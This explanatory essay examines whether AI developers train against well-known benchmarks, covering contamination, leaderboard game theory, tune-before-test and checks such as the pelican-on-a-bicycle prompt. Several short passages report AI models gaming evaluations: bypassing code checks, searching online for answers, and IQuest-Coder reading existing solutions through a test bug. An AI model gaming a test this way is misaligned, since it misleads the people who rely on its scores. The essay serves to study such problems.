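# Do AI developers train against well-known benchmarks, and what disclosure would reveal it?

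## What a benchmark is and what it means to train against one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers and companies use to compare AI models. The tasks may be school arithmetic, multiple-choice questions in law or medicine, or faults in real software for a model to repair. Many benchmarks feed a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score. Some are community benchmarks, public tests that users and researchers have adopted and keep watching, which range from formal suites with thousands of questions to a single prompt that enthusiasts try on every new release. Scores also matter commercially. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that technology executives addressing shareholders quote their company's result on MMLU, a test of about 14,000 college-level multiple-choice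 questions.

Developers therefore have a reason to train with the test in mind. "Benchmaxxing" is an informal word for tuning a model so that its benchmark scores improve more than its general usefulness. Judging whether a developer has done this requires a rough understanding of how models learn and how benchmarks are scored.

### From training data to a score

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each word from the words before it. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct word more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes fine-tuning, which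 is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can determine the reward.

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "Nadia buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 4 pencils to each of her 5 cousins. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer is 36 − 20 = 16. If a web page with this question and its answer enters the pretraining text, training makes "16" more probable after that wording, whether or not the model gets better at arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, a developer could pose the question, have the model write several solutions, and reward those that end in 16. Benchmark questions with checkable answers are therefore convenient training material.

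The pencil question imitates GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems from OpenAI. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced it. Human writers composed about 8,500 problems, each taking two to eight steps. The researchers set aside 1,000 for testing and released the other 7,500 for training. A model's score is the percentage of test problems for which its final answer matches the key. Because only the final answer counts, a model that works out 3 × 12 and 5 × 4 and subtracts gets the same credit for the pencil question as one that reproduces "16" from a web page.

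In older machine learning, a benchmark came with a fixed training set and a separate test set, so competitors differed only in the method they applied to the same data. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, contrast this with language-model benchmarks, which typically supply only test questions and let developers choose their training data. GSM8K does have a training split, but developers can also train on other data. If two companies report scores of 80% and 85%, a reader who knows only the scores cannot tell whether the difference lies in the models or in how much of their training resembled the test.

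### Seven ways to raise a score

Suppose a developer's model fails the pencil question in March, its successor passes in June, and the overall score climbs from 60% to 80%. The rise could have several quite different explanations, and two terms help to sort them. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data, whatever the cause. Targeting is a developer's choice to try to raise the score on a particular benchmark. Either can occur without the other. The table lists the explanations roughly from innocent to dishonest, not by how much they distort the score, since an accident can distort it more than a deliberate effort.

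| Way to raise the score | Contamination? | Targeting? | Do benchmark rules usually forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | No | No | No |
| Accidental contamination | Yes | No | Yes; test data should stay out of training, whatever the cause |
| Training on the official practice split | No | Usually | No; the split exists for training |
| Training on synthetic questions of the same kind | No, unless they come too close to test items | Yes | Often the rules do not mention it |
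| Training on reworded test questions | Yes | Yes, if someone reworded or kept them on purpose | In principle, but common checks miss it |
| Deliberate training on the test questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Submitting a specially tuned version | Not necessarily | Yes | It depends on the leaderboard |

A benchmark exists to detect general improvement. A better model makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, so it answers the pencil question correctly and many unpublished ones too. Even then, the benchmark can indirectly influence which training data developers choose, without their training on any test questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) points out that Google and Meta chose the pretraining mixtures for their Gemma and Llama 3 models after extensive trials, which they judged by benchmark results.

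Benchmarks can enter training data by accident because most are on the web, where developers collect text. Post-training data can also contain benchmark questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in a reinforcement-learning dataset. The Olmo team had filtered its data and has since fixed the error. In another case, the developers of the German–English model Soofi S included a science test in their training data because its only file had the default name "train", as they report in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

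How much a leaked test raises a model's score depends on how many copies are in the training data and on what training follows. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores hardly moved with up to about ten copies, but jumped to the maximum at around a hundred. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics from it.

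Their largest model had 344 million parameters (weights), tiny by current standards, and they mostly measured scores straight after pretraining. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tracked a leak through post-training as well, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. They added five copies of two test sets, including GSM8K's, to the early part of a 25-billion-token training run (a token is a word or piece of a word). Scores rose sharply, then fell back to the level of clean models. After post-training on clean data, the advantage returned and in most cases exceeded two percentage points. Fine-tuning widened the lead only on the leaked tests, while reinforcement learning also produced a smaller gain on related tests that had not leaked. A developer who checks for inflated scores only after pretraining could therefore miss the problem in good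 faith.

Developers have two common defences. One is decontamination, searching the training data for test material and removing it before training. The other is the canary string, a unique marker that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can filter those files out and others can check whether they did. The post *Reasons to care about canary strings* traces them to BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark from 2022. A developer can ignore the string, and a copy of the pencil question on a homework forum will not contain it.

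Training on a benchmark's official practice split involves no test questions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI mixed data from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH into GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning. OpenAI checked that GSM8K's test questions were absent and advised readers to treat the GSM8K score as lying between "true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning", meaning between the score of a model that has seen only a few examples and that of one trained specifically for the benchmark. This disclosure is useful because readers can still compare GPT-4 with a rival that wasn't trained on the practice split, but they know to give the comparison less weight.

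A developer who wants more practice problems than the split provides can generate them. *TinyGSM* (2023), whose stated goal was to pass 80% on GSM8K, used an OpenAI model to write word problems in the benchmark's style, with solutions in code. Fine-tuning on these raised a small model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%. For the pencil question, a similar practice problem might be: "A bus carries 40 passengers. At each of 3 stops, 6 get off and 2 get on. How many are aboard at the end?" Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for training on material like the benchmark's questions but not on the questions themselves. They insist that it is not malpractice, and Chen and colleagues add that benchmark rules often do not exclude it.

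Training on problems like those in a benchmark can change how models rank. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models and found that, at equal pretraining compute, those trained after November 2023 scored about 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The gap closed when the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same set of roughly 600,000 mathematics examples. This suggests that the newer models had already trained on more such material, but the evidence is indirect because the pretraining data of most of them was secret. The same fine-tuning also raised the older models' scores by about as much as the original gap, which makes the explanation hard to dismiss.

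A developer can make training questions by rewording the test questions themselves. "Omar has three cartons, each with a dozen eggs, and hands four eggs to each of five neighbours; how many remain?" is a reworded version of the pencil question. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on such rewordings matched GPT-4 on three popular benchmarks, and argues that rewordings should count as contamination. The usual filters miss them because they look for long runs of identical characters or words. Spiesberger and colleagues tried published filtering methods on training items confirmed to be equivalent to test items, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Some teams now compare meaning as well. For *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), researchers compared each of their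 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning.

There is no sharp line between a reworded question and a new one of the same kind. A question could keep the structure of the pencil question but use different numbers, such as 4 boxes of 10 crayons, with 3 crayons given to each of 6 classmates. Someone writing practice problems would consider this a new problem. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, and by that standard the crayon question is probably contamination. Many simple arithmetic questions share a few structures, so a large enough set of practice problems will contain such duplicates by chance, even if nobody copied the test.

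Nobody defends deliberately training a model on the test questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts that AI agents take, repeats an older description of the practice as "the cardinal sin" of evaluation in machine learning. If a developer puts the pencil question and its answer in the training set, perhaps many times over, the score becomes a poor measure of the model's ability to do arithmetic.

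Submitting a specially tuned version need not involve test data either. The developer may prepare one model for the leaderboard and release another, or try many variants and publish the best result. The score may accurately measure the tested model, but the developer deceives customers if it lets them believe they are getting that model when they are not.

Scores can also mislead because of what a model does during the test. Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, describes models that bypass the checks on their code or search the internet for the answers. This can happen without the developer choosing it and without any test material in training, and it calls for different remedies.

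### Why intent is harder to establish than contamination

Contamination means that benchmark questions appear in the training data. Anyone who holds the data can check by searching for them, although reworded copies are harder to find. Finding a question doesn't show that the developer targeted the benchmark, because the same text could have come from a web crawl, a hired writer who borrowed a problem, or a manager who wanted a better score. Targeting is a deliberate decision, and the evidence for it is in internal messages, data orders and employees' memories.

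The circumstances in which test questions turn up in training data reveal less about a developer's intent than one might expect. It seems reasonable to be more suspicious when the questions are in post-training data, which developers select with care, than in a crawl of the whole web, and when they make up half a test set rather than a few stray items. The Olmo dataset fit both descriptions, but the cause was an error in a project that publishes its data for anyone to inspect. A developer can also target a benchmark for months with synthetic problems and leave no test question behind for a search to find. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that nobody can, in general, detect or prohibit training on the test task.

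Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually cannot run even the simpler search. They can instead ask for test conditions that depend less on trust. Benchmark authors can withhold some test questions, called a held-out set, so that developers cannot train on them. In third-party evaluation, someone other than the developer runs the test, so the developer cannot choose which result to report, provided the evaluator tests the model that customers will use.

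Proving that a developer targeted a benchmark would not settle whether it did anything wrong. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ask why knowledge of the task should not inform training. They cite the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training. If parents and teachers want a model that solves word problems, training on half a million of them makes the product better, and the GSM8K score rises as a result.

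The defence works only to the extent that the benchmark measures what users want. MMLU is supposed to test knowledge, and models from after November 2023 outscored older ones on it by about seven points for the same amount of computation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped listing the options and instead checked which answer each model found most probable as a continuation of the question, the lead disappeared. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, which few customers need, and did not necessarily know more. Spiesberger and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned a model on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but did not improve on a related test, though that test was so hard for the model that a small gain might not have shown.

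Preparation is useful, rather than benchmaxxing, if the gain carries over to tasks outside the benchmark, and an outsider can sometimes measure that without knowing the developer's motives. When the aim is only to rank models fairly, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose that the evaluator give every model the same training on the task before scoring it, a method later work calls tune-before-test.

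## What a developer gains and risks by raising a score

Training for a benchmark takes computing time and staff, so it makes sense for a developer only if a higher score brings something in return. Companies do not publish how many customers a score won them, but their announcements show how they use scores in public. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) reviewed the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by eleven leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The announcements for 112 of the models highlighted at least one benchmark. Together, the announcements named 231 different benchmarks.

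Most of these benchmarks are little help in comparing companies, because 63.2% were cited by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The exceptions include GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions; LiveCodeBench, which tests programming; and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on what they wanted to say about their product. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" that help a company position its product.

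A developer with hundreds of tests to choose from can look good more easily by reporting the ones its model happens to do well on than by training for any of them. But a customer choosing between two companies can compare them only on tests that both report, so the temptation to train for a test is presumably strongest for the handful that everyone cites. Baack and colleagues did not examine this. Their data cover a single year of announcements and record what developers advertised, which may differ from what persuaded customers to buy.

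There is less evidence that higher scores attract customers. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, but better models would attract more customers even if nobody looked at a leaderboard. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a mathematical study of benchmark design, assumes that the top model gets a disproportionate share of attention, follow-on contracts and API traffic (requests from other companies' software).

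First place on a leaderboard may be worth less than it would be in a winner-take-all market. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analysed LM Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between two models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. It found that the top of the field has become more crowded while usage has spread across more developers. However, OpenRouter users can switch models easily and may not be typical customers.

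### Training that takes its cue from the test

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the rival company Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that a wish for good scores can influence the people who design a model's training, without anyone planning to cheat. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had remarked that models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply, and Sutskever offered this as one of two explanations. The other, which he called the more whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded.

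Sutskever said that developers want all the data in pretraining, so nobody has to think hard about which text to use. In reinforcement learning, somebody has to decide which environments to build. An environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams producing them. He thinks these teams want the model to look good on release day, so they "take inspiration from the evals" (evaluations) when they ask what training would help.

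Sutskever called this inadvertent. It is targeting all the same, since someone asks how to raise a particular score and then builds training for the purpose. What may be inadvertent is the result, a model that does better on tests than in ordinary work. Patel replied that the real reward hackers are the human researchers who focus too much on the evals. (Reward hacking usually means that a model exploits a flaw in how its trainers score it.)

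Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solving every problem and memorising every technique, with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate variations. If he is right, one model can be much more useful to a customer than another with the same score.

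This is second-hand testimony about other companies. Sutskever also has a stake in the argument because his own company, which had raised $3 billion according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), is pursuing new research ideas rather than more of the same training. Still, his account doesn't assume that anyone meant to cheat, and it fits the evidence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models no longer outperformed older ones on GSM8K once the older ones had been trained on the same material.

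### Why the contest may never settle

Chen and colleagues use a game to ask whether competition among developers who all have this incentive could reach an equilibrium. Each developer has a model with a fixed underlying ability θ and chooses an amount of effort e, meaning extra training aimed only at this benchmark. The model then scores v(θ, e), a number between 0 and 1, and the leaderboard ranks the models by score. The developer in first place receives a reward R₁, the second receives R₂, and so on, with no reward larger than the one above it. These rewards represent users and visibility. Effort has a cost c(e), and each additional unit costs at least as much as the one before. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus c(e).

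They make three assumptions about scores. With equal effort, the more capable model scores higher. More effort never lowers a score, but it helps less as the score approaches a ceiling. And the extra effort the weaker model needs to reach the same score as the stronger one does not shrink as that score rises.

An outcome of this game is stable if no developer could do better by changing only its own level of effort. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Chen and colleagues first prove that in any stable outcome the ranking follows ability, apart from ties. If a weaker model ranked above an abler one, the abler model's developer could reach the higher score with less additional effort than the weaker model's developer had needed. If the effort was worthwhile for the weaker model's developer, it would be worthwhile for the abler model's developer too. That developer would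 then raise its score, so the original outcome could not have been stable.

They next show that nobody trains for the test in a stable outcome. The developer in last place receives the last-place reward whatever it spends, unless it overtakes someone, so it may as well spend nothing. The developer above it can then keep its place for free and spends nothing either. The same reasoning applies at each rank up to the top. That leaves zero effort by everyone as the only candidate, and it is stable only if no developer can profit by overtaking the model directly above. For the top two places, trouble starts when

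R₁ − R₂ > c(e₂),

where e₂ is the least effort with which the second model would pass the first. If the gap in reward exceeds the cost of overtaking at any pair of neighbouring ranks, the game has no stable outcome.

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, so each question is worth about half a point. Suppose model A answers 158 correctly and model B answers 157, with no special training for either. First place brings $10 million more business than second, and B's developer could gain two more correct answers for $1 million. It spends the money, takes the lead and comes out $9 million ahead. A's developer then spends a similar sum to win first place back.

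Each round of benchmark training costs more than the last, until one of the two developers would have to spend over $10 million in total to get ahead. That developer stops paying for benchmark training. Nobody is then contesting its rival's lead, so the rival cuts back too, and the race can begin again. If first place had been worth only $500,000 more than second, B's developer would never have started.

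Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that flat rewards discourage developers from overtaking one another, because small gaps between ranks make overtaking unprofitable. They say this after the proof, but when introducing the result they write that developers keep trying to overtake one another when rewards are "sufficiently flat". They also state in the abstract that current benchmarks lead to games with no equilibrium. They prove this only where the reward gap outweighs the effort of overtaking, and they do not measure the rewards on any real leaderboard. The proof also does not rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose their effort partly at random.

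The theorem does offer a way to guess where the pressure will be greatest. If only first place matters, the pressure is greatest at the top; if customers look at the top ten, it is greatest around tenth and eleventh place. Overtaking is easiest where scores lie close together, as on old benchmarks that nearly every good model passes and on new ones that every model fails. The crowding that Raman and colleagues observed should therefore make overtaking easier. But the spread of usage across developers may make it less rewarding, so the two trends could have opposite effects on the pressure.

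### The same practice for every model

Leaderboard organisers have little control over the rewards for a high score, which come from customers and the press. But they can make it harder to overtake a rival by using tune-before-test, which gives every model the same additional training before scoring. A developer can still train privately for the benchmark beforehand, but this adds little beyond what the shared training provides.

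The benefit of extra training shrinks quickly in the curves that Chen and colleagues fit to real training runs. On a suitably stretched scale, a model's score rises in line with the natural logarithm of 1 + e, where e is the number of training steps. The first 100 steps raise that logarithm from 0 to 4.6, but another 100 after 3,000 shared steps raise it only from 8.01 to 8.04.

To estimate how much extra training a model would need to overtake a more capable one, researchers trained five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on Winogrande. This is a common-sense test in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. The researchers used size as a proxy for ability and trained each model for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples. The fitted curves imply that if the models had no shared training on the test, one of them could overtake the next with 18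 extra steps, or 144 examples. If all of them had first trained for 3,000 steps, the easiest change in the ranking would take 384,668 extra steps, or about three million examples.

The second figure is an extrapolation to 128 times the length of the longest run, and a slightly different curve could change it a great deal. The general finding that overtaking becomes much harder is more believable than the exact number. The five models also come from one family, and Chen and colleagues assume that all started with roughly the same preparation. Models from competing companies may not follow the same pattern as closely.

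An evaluator might need far fewer than 3,000 steps. Chen and colleagues estimate that about four shared steps would remove the incentive to overtake for the pair of Qwen models that is hardest to keep in order, given a reward gap equivalent to 1,000 steps of training. The estimate leaves out a constant factor, so it shouldn't be used to choose the actual number of steps. How the estimate grows is more informative. For this pair, a reward gap eight times as large requires only about twice as many shared steps.

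Tune-before-test requires extra training, which someone must pay for, and the evaluator needs either the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, which the developer of a closed model may not offer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting score also mixes what a model can already do with how well it adapts during the evaluation. The argument for the method also depends on each model having a ceiling set by its ability. A model that has memorised the test answers has no such ceiling, so the method corrects for unequal practice better than for leaked questions.

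### When scores are noisy and developers can improve their models

In the game that Chen and colleagues analyse, developers know one another's abilities, scores contain no luck, and there is no penalty for being caught. Real scores are partly luck. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and different settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the benchmark has so few questions that these differences were not statistically significant. With that much variation, a half-point lead is almost no evidence that one model is better than another.

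Luck also changes the incentive, because a little extra training makes first place more likely without guaranteeing it. The expected reward therefore rises gradually instead of jumping once a lab passes its rival's score. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* analyzes a race between two evenly matched labs with noisy scores. A stable outcome exists only if the noise is large enough relative to the difference between the prizes. Both labs then make the same effort, which ends the cycle of overtaking, but they keep spending without gaining on each other.

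Raman and colleagues reach a related result for developers who care about how often their model beats others, rather than its exact rank. Their contest has a stable outcome if returns on investment diminish strongly enough relative to how a lead translates into wins. In their model, developers spend money on abilities such as mathematics and coding, which customers may well want. Chen and colleagues instead hold ability fixed, so a developer can buy only a better score.

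Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model both options in a single contest. Each entrant has a private level of expertise and divides effort between two kinds of work. Creative effort, such as designing a new method, improves performance more for entrants with more expertise, while mechanistic effort, such as trying one setting after another until the score goes up, works equally well for everyone. Whoever runs the contest sees only the final performance. To isolate the effect of competition, the researchers compare each entrant's choices with what the same entrant would do if there were no prizes and the only benefit came from the performance itself. An entrant counts as a manipulator if the prizes lead them to increase their mechanistic effort but not their creative effort.

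In this contest, only the weakest entrants manipulate. Creative work yields so little for them that they put all their additional effort into mechanistic work. Bigger gaps between the prizes for each rank make the group of manipulators smaller, because they lead everyone to aim for a higher performance. Mechanistic work brings less and less as an entrant does more of it, so for some entrants creative work eventually becomes the better use of time.

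This result and that of Chen and colleagues, in which big steps between ranks set off the race, address different questions, although they seem to contradict each other. Which one applies probably depends on how far ahead a developer is planning. In the last weeks before a release, a company can do little to improve its model's underlying ability but can still train for a test. Over several years, a large prize may pay for better research.

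The encouraging result from Qiu and colleagues is also limited, because a strong entrant who does more of both creative and mechanistic work does not count as a manipulator. If prizes are steep enough, even the most expert entrants, who would otherwise do only creative work, may add mechanistic effort to hold their rank. Fewer entrants would then rely on gaming alone, but the total amount of gaming could still rise.

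The paper uses roughly 1,500 programs that contestants made public from 28 competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, between 2010 and 2021. A language model classified the techniques in each program. Expert contestants used more creative techniques than the others and about as many mechanistic ones. Only about 3% of entries had public code, and contestants who share their work may differ from those who don't. The paper gives the race between language-model developers as one example of such a contest, but its data come from Kaggle contestants rather than AI companies, so applying the result to developers is an argument by analogy.

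### How many tests it takes to rig a ranking

Many leaderboards combine dozens of tests into one ranking, and a developer that wants first place must decide how many of the tests to train on. Gordienko and colleagues calculate the smallest number needed by treating the leaderboard as an election. Each test is a voter who ranks the models, and training on a test bribes that voter to put the developer's model first.

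How much of a benchmark a developer must train on to take the lead depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines results. Suppose a model averages 70% across MMLU's 57 subjects and the leader averages 75%. The model trails by a total of 285 points. If it scores 40% in each of its five weakest subjects, training on the answers to those five can add as many as 300 points, which is enough to pass the leader.

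Under mean win rate, the leaderboard instead calculates the share of models that each model matches or beats in each subject, then averages those shares across subjects. Once a model leads a subject, further points there do not raise its win rate, so large gains in a few subjects cannot make up for a middling position in the rest. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many subjects each of 22 models would have to be trained on to top the MMLU ranking. The median was 16 of 57 under the plain average and 44.5 under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the medians were 13 and 22.

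Those medians describe typical models, many of which start far behind. A model already near the top needs a smaller gain to reach first place. On MMLU, 14% of the models could have ranked first under the plain average by training on at most five subjects, compared with 5% under mean win rate. Both figures are rough because they are based on only 22 models.

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This gives leaderboards only limited protection, because standard optimisation software can find the exact answer for benchmarks of the usual size. They used such software to obtain their own figures.

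Their calculations assume the best case for a developer that cheats, in which training on a test raises the model's score on it to 100%, does no harm elsewhere, and provokes no response from rivals. The leaks that Kocyigit and Yildirim followed through post-training typically gave an advantage of only a few percentage points, so a real developer would probably have to train on more tests than the calculated minimum. Each additional test costs money and, as Gordienko and colleagues note, makes detection more likely.

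Choosing a ranking rule to discourage cheating has a drawback. Under mean win rate, a model's rank can change when other models join or leave the list, and small differences in score can affect its rank too much. For those reasons, HELM, a Stanford University project that had used mean win rate, switched to mean score in a version released in 2025.

### What exposure costs

Chen and colleagues leave out what happens to a developer that gets caught. A simple inequality, offered here only as an illustration, puts it back in. Targeting a benchmark pays if

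G > c + p × L,

where G is what the higher score brings in, c is the cost of obtaining it, p is the chance that the targeting comes to light, and L is the loss if it does. Take the $10 million and $1 million from the earlier example, and suppose that exposure would cost the developer $30 million in lost business. Targeting then pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 30%. Disclosure works by raising p. If new reporting requirements lifted it from 10% to 40%, the expected loss would go from $3 million to $12 million, and the developer would do better to leave the benchmark alone.

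*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun, Touchent and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of English–French models, sketches a fuller account of this trade-off. Each developer chooses what share of its training data comes from benchmarks, from none to all of it. The developer gains in proportion to its lead over the average rival. It loses a fixed amount if it uses any benchmark data, a further amount that grows with the share, and a penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. That chance also rises with the share, and detection is certain when a developer trains on benchmark data alone. The loss that grows with the share reflects the report's own experiments, in which steering training towards benchmarks sometimes seemed to weaken a model's general abilities.

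In *Gaperon*'s game, a developer's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do, because a little more contamination improves its relative position by the same amount either way. If contaminating benefits one developer, it benefits all of them, so they settle on the same level of contamination. None gains a lead, and each is worse off than if all had abstained. The contest settles, unlike the one Chen and colleagues feared, because rewards grow gradually with a developer's lead instead of jumping from rank to rank. A heavy enough penalty, or a fast enough rise in the chance of detection, brings contamination back to zero for everyone.

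A developer is much more likely to be caught inventing a score than training for the test. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark, so an invented score would soon be discovered. Epoch AI found that the scores developers report on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs. This is good evidence that developers report their results honestly, but it doesn't show how the models came to score so well. An outsider who has neither the training data nor a witness needs a new test on which the advantage disappears to show that a developer trained for the old one.

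Exposure may also come too late to matter. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a programming model that attracted wide attention in the days after its release. It then emerged that the model had exploited a bug in the test to read existing solutions in the software's version history. The article does not suggest that the developer planned this, but a developer that did plan such a thing could hope to keep some of the customers it won before the correction, which would make G large and L small in the inequality.

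The size of L depends on what people think of the practice, so greater openness will not discourage a practice that customers don't mind. OpenAI openly trained GPT-4 on GSM8K's official practice questions and had little to fear from anyone finding out, but Meta's reputation suffered after it released Llama 4, as a later section describes.

Apart from the risk of being caught, a developer has a reason not to train against benchmarks because it needs to know how good its models are. If its tests no longer measure what they used to, it will make bad decisions about which mixture of training data to use or whether a new method is worth another month of computing time. But this gives it a reason to protect only the tests it relies on. Baack and colleagues think the benchmarks in announcements are unlikely to reflect the full set that companies use internally. A developer can therefore train for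 the public tests and keep a private set out of training for its own decisions, in which case its need for accurate measurement does little for anyone outside the company.

Disclosure has to cover the practice it is meant to reveal. A developer's report that it removed exact copies of test questions doesn't help readers discover that it generated half a million similar ones. Openness also carries a risk for honest developers, because it exposes accidents too. The Olmo team's mistake with ZebraLogic became public because the team had published its training data. A company that made the same mistake with unpublished data would probably have heard nothing about it. If readers treat every leak as cheating, they will mostly penalize the developers that publish the most and give the others another reason to keep their data private.

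## The pelican on a bicycle and GSM1k: checking a known test against new equivalents

An outsider who cannot see a developer's training data can still look for signs that a model was trained for a famous benchmark by writing a second test. Such a model should do better on the benchmark than on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Matching the difficulty is hard, so a lower score on the new tasks may mean that training inflated the old score, or only that the new tasks are harder. It therefore helps to know how far the score falls for a model that was not trained for the benchmark.

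*CoEval* (2026) tried this calculation on a small Qwen model that the researchers had fine-tuned until it memorised 200 questions from SciQ, a public science test. The model answered all 200 correctly but only 74% of 100 new questions, a gap of 26 points. A clean model scored 62.5% on the original questions and 53% on the new ones, a gap of about 10 points. The new questions were therefore somewhat harder, and memorising explained only the other 16 points of the fine-tuned model's gap. The fine-tuned model still beat the clean one on the new questions, so a good score on new questions does not rule out memorising.

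### The pelican prompt

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, gives every major new model the same prompt: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code that describes each shape and its position and colour, so a model that produces only text can draw one. Willison publishes the drawings for readers to judge.

The benchmark began as a joke, but a developer could gain from doing well on it. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, notes that comments with the pelican drawings are often among the most upvoted when Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, discusses a new model. The site's readers include many people who choose the models their companies' software uses.

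Willison's readers often asked how he knew that developers weren't training models to draw pelicans on bicycles. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), he mainly answered that they would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and much worse drawings would reveal the training. He added that the best models still drew laughably bad pelicans, so any such training wasn't working well. He also quoted Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who said "we do not hill climb on svg art", meaning that the company doesn't repeatedly adjust its models to improve such drawings. This denial covers only OpenAI at that time, and outsiders cannot check it.

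Three months later, Willison wrote in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (2026) that he thought Google's new model had drawn the best pelican so far. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and advertised its improved SVG animation. Jeff Dean, who leads Google's work on Gemini, posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and an ostrich on roller skates. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Willison recalled his threat to test other animals and praised Google for showing something its older models could not do.

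Google chose the examples in the video, so they aren't evidence of how well the model usually draws, but they do reveal the weakness in Willison's argument. His check catches a developer that trained only for pelicans on bicycles, but a developer that expects the check can train for many other animals too.

### 1,008 drawings

In July 2026 Castillo ran the check systematically, pairing eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, drew each of the 48 pairs three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated every drawing from 1 to 5 for the animal, for the vehicle and for how well the two fitted together. Each drawing's score was the average of these three ratings.

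Pelicans ranked sixth among the eight animals and bicycles fifth among the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 pairs. Heavy training would be expected to produce a higher rank, but some things are harder to draw, so a model trained heavily on the pelican might still draw it worse than a cat on a skateboard. The judge found a missing or disconnected part, such as the handlebars or a pedal, in two-thirds of the bicycles. Wording also affected the results, because models often took "plane" to mean a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it.

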